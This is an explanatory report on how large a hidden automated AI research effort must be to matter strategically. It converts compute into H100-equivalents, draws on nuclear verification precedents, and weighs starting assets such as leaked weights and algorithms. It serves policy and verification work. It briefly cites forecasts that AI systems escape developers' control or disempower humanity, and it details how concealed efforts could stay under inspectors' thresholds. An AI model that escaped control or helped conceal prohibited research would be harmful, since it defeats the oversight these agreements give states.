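# How Large a Hidden Automated AI Research Effort Must Be to Matter Strategically

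## Background: agreements, hidden efforts and units of compute

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The AI systems propose ideas, write code to test them, run the experiments and interpret the results. Several groups have proposed agreements to limit or stop this research. If states signed one, some party might continue in secret, and inspectors would need to know how large a hidden effort must be to matter strategically. Size here means compute, which is the processing power (or the total number of calculations) used to train, test and run AI systems.

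As of late 2026, the automation is partial. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Taken far enough, this trend leads to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. The company was developing its systems about twice as quickly in the autumn of 2026 as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent monitoring group, had close access to the company for the assessment, but Anthropic redacted most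 of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the estimate.

### Why restrict research, and why a party might continue

The case for restricting AI research as well as large training runs is that the inputs to AI can substitute for one another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the main drivers of progress. An agreement that caps only compute leaves the other two unrestricted. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so algorithmic progress would keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous system until a training run below the cap was enough.

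In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn of a feedback loop in which AIs that do AI research produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They expect developers to reach that level before anyone knows how to keep such systems from disempowering humanity. The feedback loop is a forecast, and its speed depends on how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow it. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how large that effect is.

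A party that doubts others will comply with a pause has a reason to continue its research. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, Anthropic has acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that without firm verification competing nations might ignore a pause and take the lead. A state could therefore start a hidden effort to win, or as insurance against someone else's. The potential gain from a hidden effort also grows as compliance improves, because once everyone else has stopped, even a slow effort eventually takes the lead.

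Scher considers several kinds of violators. A state might run a secret project with its own data centers and professional security. An established AI company, generally law-abiding and known to the inspectors, would already have the skill and hardware. Academics and other researchers with few resources might violate the agreement out of conviction, but Scher expects them to progress slowly, or through some new paradigm, if at all. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to about 1–10% of its pre-agreement level, but calls this figure speculative.

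Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a secret project that relies on human researchers must recruit from a small pool. If the researchers are AIs, they can be copied, and the scarce resource becomes the chips needed to run them and test their ideas. This is the main reason to measure a hidden effort in compute rather than staff.

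### Three kinds of regime

How much compute a hidden effort needs to matter strategically depends on what an agreement lets everyone else do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), confine all but very small groups of chips to monitored facilities, and ban research that advances toward superintelligence or endangers verification. People could go on using existing AI. The frontier, meaning the most capable systems that declared developers have, would stay roughly where it is, so a hidden effort would have a fixed target.

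Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a managed slowdown. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and then scale slowly together, delaying superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the deal and predicts the effects that would follow from it. Declared developers (the organizations whose work and compute the inspectors know about) keep growing, so a hidden effort would have to catch up with developers that are still advancing, but it could read their published methods.

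The third regime caps the share of compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log its workloads, sort them into capabilities research and everything else, and publish totals that an independent auditor checks. Compute above the cap would move to serving customers, safety research and similar uses. They roughly forecast that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI-driven progress, by a year. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement. Under this regime, inspectors may know about every chip, and the hidden effort would be research that a company has logged as something else.

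Much then depends on what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Ignoring those activities makes sense when the aim is to slow a large company, but less so when the aim is to find small hidden efforts, because much algorithmic progress starts with small experiments.

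### What research uses compute for

AI research uses compute for experiments, for final training runs, and for running the AIs that do the research. A hidden effort can reduce some of these uses more than others.

Scher cites a finding by Barnett that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models, using the capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Other ideas need far more compute. Practitioners report that many methods that work in small trials scale poorly, and the benefit of some of the most consequential innovations differs between small and large training runs. An effort limited to small experiments can find promising ideas, but it will be unclear which of them work at larger scales.

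A final training run produces the model that a developer uses or releases. It includes post-training, which improves an already trained model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scored attempts. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development (R&D) compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million of $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, though MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without one model family, Hailuo. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

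A developer that already knows which methods work should be able to skip much of this exploration, so the total cost of its model would be closer to the cost of the final run. This matters a great deal for a hidden effort, which may inherit frontier methods. The evidence is thin. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

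Running the AI researchers is inference, the use of a finished model to produce output. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that developers regularly disclose how they allocate compute, offers a clue to how much compute this takes. The company estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is at best an indication of the compute used to run the researchers themselves, since AI-driven research can include experiments as well as the models' own reasoning. Converting inference compute into a number of workers is harder still. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain gives around 100,000 workers,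 about 500 times fewer than the main estimate.

Labor and experiments also depend on each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labor here can be human or artificial. Ten times the labor with the same R&D compute makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. A project with as much research labor as a leading company but a tenth of its R&D compute would progress at about 35% of that company's speed. The exponents are assumptions, and people dispute the relative weight of the two inputs. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli argues that the share is below half if you count the extra R&D compute the company had reason to buy as its researchers became more productive.

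### Converting chips into calculations

Agreements and researchers usually state the size of a training run in total FLOP, while an inspector counts chips. One formula connects them:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a workload achieves in practice. The reference chip is Nvidia's H100, and one H100-equivalent (H100e) is an amount of AI hardware with the processing performance of one H100. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, over the 31.5 million seconds in a year, it performs

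10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP.

An H100e-year is the work one H100-equivalent does in a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100e-years, which could mean 8,000 chips running for a year or 32,000 chips running for three months.

A limit in FLOP corresponds to half as much hardware if the violator trains in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the 16-bit rate. At the same utilization, an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations therefore needs only about 4,000 H100e-years. The choice of precision barely changes how many H100e a set of chips counts as. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by 8-bit performance, but for most chips peak speed rises as bit width falls, so the ratio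 between one chip and another stays about the same.

Utilization can matter more than precision. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization on the H800 for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The H800 has the H100's peak speed but worse memory and interconnect bandwidth. Denain and Wu assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, between 1% and 20% in different parts of their analysis, because much of that stage is inference.

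| Number format | Utilization | H100e-years for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 40% | 4,000 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 8,000 |
| 8-bit | 15% | 11,000 |
| 16-bit | 15% | 21,000 |
| 16-bit | 5% | 63,000 |

The highest figure is about 16 times the lowest, for nominally the same training run. Converting any threshold from FLOP into chips introduces at least some of this uncertainty.

### How much compute exists and who uses it

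At the end of 2025, OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. OpenAI's compute was about 1.74 million H100e, which implies a world operating stock of roughly 12 to 17 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, as of November 2026. Extrapolating the operating stock at that rate gives roughly 30 to 45 million H100e at the end of 2026. The same page estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

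OpenAI was probably the largest user of AI compute among the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it used 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind followed at 1.58 million, though the two intervals overlap. Anthropic had about 1.19 million, Meta's frontier lab just under 1 million and SpaceXAI about 615,000. Together the five used about 6 million, probably less than half of the world's operating stock.

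These holdings figures are a year out of date, and spending rose steeply during that year. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling annually. If OpenAI's hardware grew only as fast as its spending, it would have around 5 million H100e by the end of 2026, though this figure is also a projection.

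Roughly half or more of a leading developer's compute goes to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, with a larger share for R&D the year before. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses press reports of $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference in 2025, a research share of 60%. Larsen and Dean illustrate their disclosure format with a hypothetical company that devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research. The 2025 split implies that OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100e for research alone at the end of that year.

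A stock of 8,000 H100e is less than 0.1% of what was operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The largest data center by compute in Epoch AI's records, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100e and could in principle perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days at 40% utilization. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of that capacity, or close to 80,000 H100e, and would need five to six weeks to do the same.

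A small percentage of a large developer's compute is also a large amount of compute. On the website for their proposal, Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could hold the error in a company's disclosures to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, the margin of error for a developer of OpenAI's size at the end of 2025 would be about 100,000 H100e, enough for a dozen training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

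## Deciding what counts as strategically significant

Before a count of hidden chips can show whether the effort behind them matters, someone must decide which outcomes would change the strategic situation, and then estimate how much compute would bring them about. Nuclear inspectors and arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem since the 1950s. Depending on the treaty, they have measured significance in kilograms, in effects on the military balance, or in months.

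### The IAEA's significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programs to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors use the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should worry them. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The amount is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which that isotope makes up at least 20% of the total. For uranium below that level, which needs further enrichment before use in a bomb, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

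The IAEA's figures for a significant quantity allow for the material a state would lose while converting and machining it, so a significant quantity differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, writes that it is also neither the minimum for a bomb nor roughly the amount in one, though people often describe it in these ways. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

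A lower figure means more work for inspectors. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often, a heavy burden for an agency chronically short of money. Any proposal to change the values therefore becomes a political dispute among member states. A compute threshold would involve a similar trade-off, since lowering it would mean accounting for more chips and sites.

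The IAEA combines the quantity with a timeliness goal. At each facility, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, and they must check often enough to rule out a sudden diversion of that amount. How often they must check depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb components. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier edition of the glossary, which gives the rule that detection time should roughly match this conversion time.

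| Form of material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of either | as for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | as for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

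These times are pessimistic because the IAEA assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. In recent years the agency has tailored its inspections to each state's technical capabilities, but the amounts of nuclear material it counts as significant are the same for every state.

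### Nitze's standard of effective verification

Eight kilograms of plutonium, enough for one warhead, would matter a great deal in a state with no nuclear weapons but change very little in a state with thousands. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union therefore needed a different test of significance.

Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms control negotiator, defined effective verification during Senate hearings on the INF Treaty, which eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. In his definition, quoted in Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, verification is effective if the United States can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has used much the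 same standard to judge its treaties.

Nitze's standard allows some cheating. Hafemeister, who worked on these treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gives the example of a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The radar clearly broke the treaty limiting missile defenses, but it gave the Soviet Union no militarily significant help in shooting down US missiles. The Soviets also violated the INF Treaty, for example by moving missiles on their launchers instead of separating them first, and by leaving two missiles at a base after they should have been removed. Hafemeister judged that none of the six INF violations on the US government's list was militarily significant. The Soviet Union still destroyed 1,846 missiles, as the treaty required.

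In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Small breaches may add up to a large one, or a party may be using them to test whether anyone will object.

The Congressional Research Service describes deciding whether a violation matters as essentially a political judgment. Technical errors can still distort that judgment. A separate treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests, which the United States estimated from seismic waves. In 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation, after US agencies had split three to three on the evidence. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on testing, writes that the United States had corrected too little for geological differences between the two countries' test sites. It dropped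 the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site. Converting FLOP into chips could cause similar disputes.

### Breakout time in the 2015 Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran expressed significance as breakout time, the time Iran would need to speed up its enrichment and produce enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon (*Secretary of State John Kerry's Remarks on Nuclear Deal With Iran*). The Arms Control Association's *Section 3* puts breakout time at two to three months under the interim deal of 2013 and 12 months under the final one. By December 2020, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had exceeded several of its limits, breakout time had fallen to about three to four months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021).

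The calculation depends on how much enrichment capacity Iran has, how far it has enriched its uranium, and how much of that uranium it holds. In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium. The same centrifuges reach the target sooner if they start from a larger or more enriched stock, so the negotiators restricted the stockpile as well as the centrifuges, capping Iran's low-enriched uranium at 300 kg for 15 years.

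As the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* points out, breakout time measures only how long Iran would take to accumulate enough uranium gas for one weapon, and designing and building the device would take longer. Negotiators chose this early milestone, which leaves time to act before a weapon exists. In a statement that The Iran Primer collected on the deal's first anniversary, a US official promised "more than enough time to respond" if Iran's program turned out not to be peaceful.

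Breakout time is the closest of these nuclear measures to what an AI agreement needs, because it accounts for what the violator starts with. The negotiators calculated Iran's breakout time from its capacity and stockpile. For a hidden AI effort, analysts would instead choose a time and calculate the capacity that corresponds to it.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments can also argue over a number without first agreeing on what it should achieve. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which draws lessons from the episode for limits on AI compute, argues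 that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

That is only partly true of the American number, because seismology narrowed the range of reasonable numbers but did not single out seven. In testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament* (1963), Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the United States could come down to seven because seismologists had more than halved an earlier estimate of Soviet earthquakes. Adrian Fisher of the US disarmament agency described a "peace game" in which staff went through about 170 seismic events from an average year in the Soviet Union and found 30 to 40 that seriously concerned them.

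Rusk told the senators that no particular number of inspections would make them effective. He said a hundred badly arranged inspections would give no assurance, and much depended on who chose which tremors to inspect, how large an area the inspectors could search, and for how long. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, made a similar point in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, which had no important military installations. Wiesner suggested accepting the Soviet figure of three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone, which he thought would deter secret tests about as well as a single quota of five.

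The two sides had not settled how much secret testing would matter, and neither had officials in Washington. Rusk said that any undetected violation must be too small to affect the military balance substantially, and that the president's advisers thought the American proposal met this condition. In July 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, applied a similar condition to a narrower treaty that would allow underground tests. They found "reasonable doubt" that even this treaty would meet it, and called the precise extent of the military disadvantage "difficult to assess" (*Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, 1963, published by the Office of the Historian).

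Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections that month, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and the treaty the two countries signed left underground testing legal. Agreeing on five inspections would not have helped either government work out what a successful cheat could gain. Negotiators could repeat this mistake with chips. If one state fears an uncontrollable model and another fears losing its lead, they may argue over 5,000 or 50,000 H100e while worrying about different outcomes.

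### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

A bomb needs a roughly fixed mass of nuclear material. Designers can reduce it, but physics limits by how much, and the IAEA's uranium figures have not changed since its first glossary in 1980. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, with no known comparable minimum. If, for example, methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, or about 8,000 H100e-years, would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, or fewer than 900 H100e-years. A threshold that was right when states signed an agreement could therefore be nine times too high two years later.

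Starting assets also matter more for a hidden AI effort than for a nuclear one. A state that diverts plutonium needs about the same amount however good its engineers are. A hidden AI effort that starts with the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) can skip the training that produced them, and one that knows which methods work can skip many experiments. Two efforts with identical hardware may therefore differ greatly in what they can achieve.

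The strategic significance of a given amount of compute also depends on how quickly it is used, whereas the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as significant whether a state collects it in a month or over several years. A project of 8,000 H100e-years could use 8,000 chips for a year or 1,000 chips for eight years, but after eight years the result might be worthless because everyone else had passed it. Adding chips can speed up a project only so much, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so 96,000 chips may not do in a month what 8,000 do in a year.

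Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic", which seems right. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, whereas the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly. Nitze's standard also assumes that a prompt response can cancel the benefit of cheating. That was plausible for missiles because the other side could build more of its own. If an AI lead grows by itself, the other parties may have much less time to respond, or may have to respond before the outcome occurs.

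### A definition of the threshold

The threshold for a hidden effort is the smallest compute that brings about a named outcome within a named time, given what the effort starts with. In symbols, for an outcome O, a time T and starting assets S:

C*(O, T, S) = the smallest C with which an effort that has S reaches O within T

Here C is the amount of hardware, in H100e, that the effort runs throughout the period. Better starting assets or a longer period can lower the threshold but cannot raise it. A statement such as "10,000 H100e is significant" is incomplete unless it specifies O, T and S.

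Nobody can calculate C* exactly, so any estimate will be a range, and whoever sets the threshold must choose a point in it. The IAEA's phrase "cannot be excluded" is a precedent for choosing the low end, which is safer if missing a real threat would be much worse than investigating a harmless project. But a lower threshold makes inspection more expensive, and it gives no protection if it is too low for inspectors to enforce.

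### Three outcomes that would matter

The first outcome is that the hidden effort trains a dangerous successor, a model more capable than the one that did its research and capable enough to cause a catastrophe, either because its developers lose control of it or because they use it against others. Every state has reason to care, including those with no AI industry, because the damage could spread far beyond the violator. MIRI's draft agreement is meant mainly to prevent this outcome. The successor can be dangerous even if declared developers have better models, although the danger may be smaller if they can use theirs for defense.

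A hidden effort could also catch up with declared developers by building systems as capable as their best. The state whose companies lead the field would probably care most, since it would have accepted limits on condition that its rivals did too. Under Plan A, where dozens of companies share the frontier, one more system of equal capability would not change much by itself. The concern would be that the hidden effort could then continue from the frontier at full speed while everyone else kept to the agreed pace.

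A hidden effort may gain a decisive lead in algorithms without training a large model. Its methods would be so much better than others' that its owner could overtake everyone else as soon as it used them at scale. For example, a state might openly run 1 million H100e for permitted services while its secret research made training ten times as efficient. If the state then left the agreement, it could train with 10 million H100e of effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). Rival governments and their armed forces would care most, because the declared chips would look harmless until their owner switched them to training. The lead is decisive if others cannot close it in the time they have to respond.

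These outcomes can lead to one another. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous successor, and a successor can speed up the search for better algorithms. They still need separate estimates, because an effort might reach one with far less compute than another, and the parties to an agreement may fear some more than others.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed amount of compute, such as a number of FLOP or H100e. A relative threshold is a share of the compute that declared developers use. The IAEA's kilogram thresholds are absolute, because a state's first bomb matters however many bombs other states have. Nitze's standard is closer to relative, because the importance of a few extra missiles depends on the opposing forces.

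An absolute compute threshold suits the risk that a hidden effort builds a dangerous successor. The danger depends on what the model can do, so the effort doesn't need more compute just because declared developers have bought more chips. The threshold would still need regular revision as algorithms improve. If the risk is that the hidden effort catches up with declared developers, a share is a better measure while those developers keep growing, because a number of chips that would match them this year may leave the effort far behind in three years. Under a halt, a fixed amount works again.

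An algorithmic lead is a lead over someone else, which suggests setting the threshold relative to the compute that others use for similar research, rather than their total compute. A declared developer might own millions of chips but use nearly all of them to serve customers, so a hidden project with a small fraction of that developer's total compute could still exceed what the developer uses for research.

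### Violations that matter and violations that do not

A violation of an agreement is strategically significant when the effort behind it is large enough to reach one of the three outcomes in the relevant time. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, would be twice the limit in MIRI's draft, but it would take about 160 H100e-years and would probably produce a model well behind today's frontier, unless methods had improved a great deal. Inspectors should pursue such a case, but other governments would not need to treat it as an emergency.

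An activity can also be significant without being illegal. If an agreement limited only the size of training runs, a state could legally run thousands of small experiments and gain a decisive lead in algorithms.

There are good reasons to set the legal limit well below the significance threshold. The IAEA watches for protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts of material that eventually add up to a significant quantity. Compute adds up similarly. A group with 1,000 H100e does 8,000 H100e-years of work in eight years, and several small sites may belong to one project. A wide gap also leaves room for errors in converting chips to FLOP, and lets inspectors act on the marginal violations that worried Baker before they become serious.

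In Daley's imagined agreement, the United States and China decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. If they wait to decide until inspectors find something, each government will judge the evidence when it already has a stake in the answer.

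## Listing what the hidden effort starts with

Depending on what it starts with, a hidden effort might need tens of thousands of H100e-years to reach a given result, or none at all. Suppose the goal were a model as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 5,300 H100e-years in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. An effort that also had to discover the methods would need far more. If the final run used about a tenth of its research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total would be around 55,000 H100e-years.

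Less than six months after GPT-5's release, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, against 150 for GPT-5, with overlapping error ranges. Training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 460 H100e-years. Moonshot published the weights, so anyone could download the model without using any compute to train it.

Any estimate of the compute needed therefore has to specify the starting assets, mainly model weights, algorithms, training data, the outputs of stronger models, and skilled people.

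### Model weights

An effort that starts with a model's weights does not have to repeat the training and experiments that produced them, but it must still pay to run the model and to build anything better. Running a single copy can be cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. Running thousands of copies as researchers is much more expensive. To get a better model, the effort can post-train the one it has, which may bring only limited gains, or train a successor from scratch. The old model can supply research labor and training material for the successor, but the successor still needs its own training run.

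A hidden effort can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights), steal weights, or keep a model it had before the agreement. A retained model stays at the frontier for as long as a halt holds, but under a managed slowdown it falls further behind each year. Stolen weights can come from the newest model at the time of the theft. Anyone can download open weights, and nobody can recall the copies, so inspectors should assume every hidden effort has them.

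### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best publicly available proprietary models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated each open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a proprietary model had scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier. The proprietary leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

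By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had put the lag in that field at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

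Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by four to six months on tests whose data is public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, so the private results are probably a better guide to how useful the model would be for research. Raschka notes that developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Three months is therefore near the low end of the plausible range, and four to seven months seems a safer working estimate. None of these tests directly measures the ability to do AI research.

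A model several months behind can still be formidable. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

These lags are short because companies keep publishing new weights. Plan A would keep frontier weights secret, so a hidden effort in 2035 might have only an open-weight model from 2029, unless companies kept releasing weaker models. A complete halt would preserve the gap that existed when the halt began.

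### Algorithms

A hidden effort that uses published or leaked algorithms doesn't have to repeat the experiments that produced them, and its own training runs need less compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An effort that inherits the methods gets this roughly threefold yearly gain without doing the research. It must still pay for training, for data and for running the finished model.

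Algorithms are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are in code, documents and the minds of its staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that many of these methods are compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Someone who steals a model's weights also gets some of the methods behind them.

Some methods are more useful to a small effort than others. *AI 2040* distinguishes new architectures and optimization algorithms, which researchers can easily pass on, from software designed for particular hardware and from methods that depend on scale. A hidden effort with 5,000 chips may gain little from knowing exactly how a company trains on a million.

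### Data, outputs and people

An effort that starts with good training data doesn't have to collect, filter or generate it, including the large sets of practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but it must still do the full training run. Open weights rarely come with such data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An effort that downloads such a model can train it further but cannot reproduce it without rebuilding the data. Rebuilding the data is becoming a larger task, as Epoch AI found in 2025 that training data per active parameter (a weight the model uses for each piece of text) had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022 in open-weight models.

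The outputs of a stronger model can replace some of that data. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on text that another has produced, such as worked solutions to hard problems. The developer avoids much of the trial and error of finding those solutions but still has to pay for training the student.

Producing the text takes little compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token (a word or part of a word). Producing 100 billion tokens would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 13 H100e-years even at 5% utilization. An effort that has the stronger model's weights can produce as much text as it needs, while one that relies on a commercial service loses its supply if the company cuts off access. Training on this text also does more to help a student model approach the stronger model than to surpass it.

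Skilled people reduce the number of experiments an effort needs because they know which ideas have already failed and how to get a large training run working. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, an effort with half as much R&D compute needs about 1.8 times as much research labor to keep the same pace, and one with a tenth as much compute needs about 6.6 times as much labor. The model may overstate how well labor can substitute for compute at such extremes, since no number of researchers can test a large-scale method without chips. Researchers also can't reduce the calculations in a final run once they have chosen the method. An AI system that can do AI research could replace many of these people, but running it takes compute.

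### How much progress would leak during an agreement

A hidden effort may also keep receiving assets after the agreement starts. The AI Futures Project compared how much of declared developers' later progress would reach the hidden effort under three levels of openness. Under total research transparency, developers publish nearly all code and algorithms but keep weights and much of the data secret. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure site but go home afterward, and partly redacted reports leave the site. Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site and can send almost nothing out.

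An author of *AI 2040* assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. The first half reaches a hidden effort when methods and data leak. The second reaches it only when weights leak, because the weights contain what the training compute bought. The calculation is

usable progress = 0.5 × (share of algorithms and data leaked) + 0.5 × (share of weights leaked)

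| Regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Calculation | Usable progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 33.5% + 5% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 23.5% + 0.5% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% + 0.05% | 7% |

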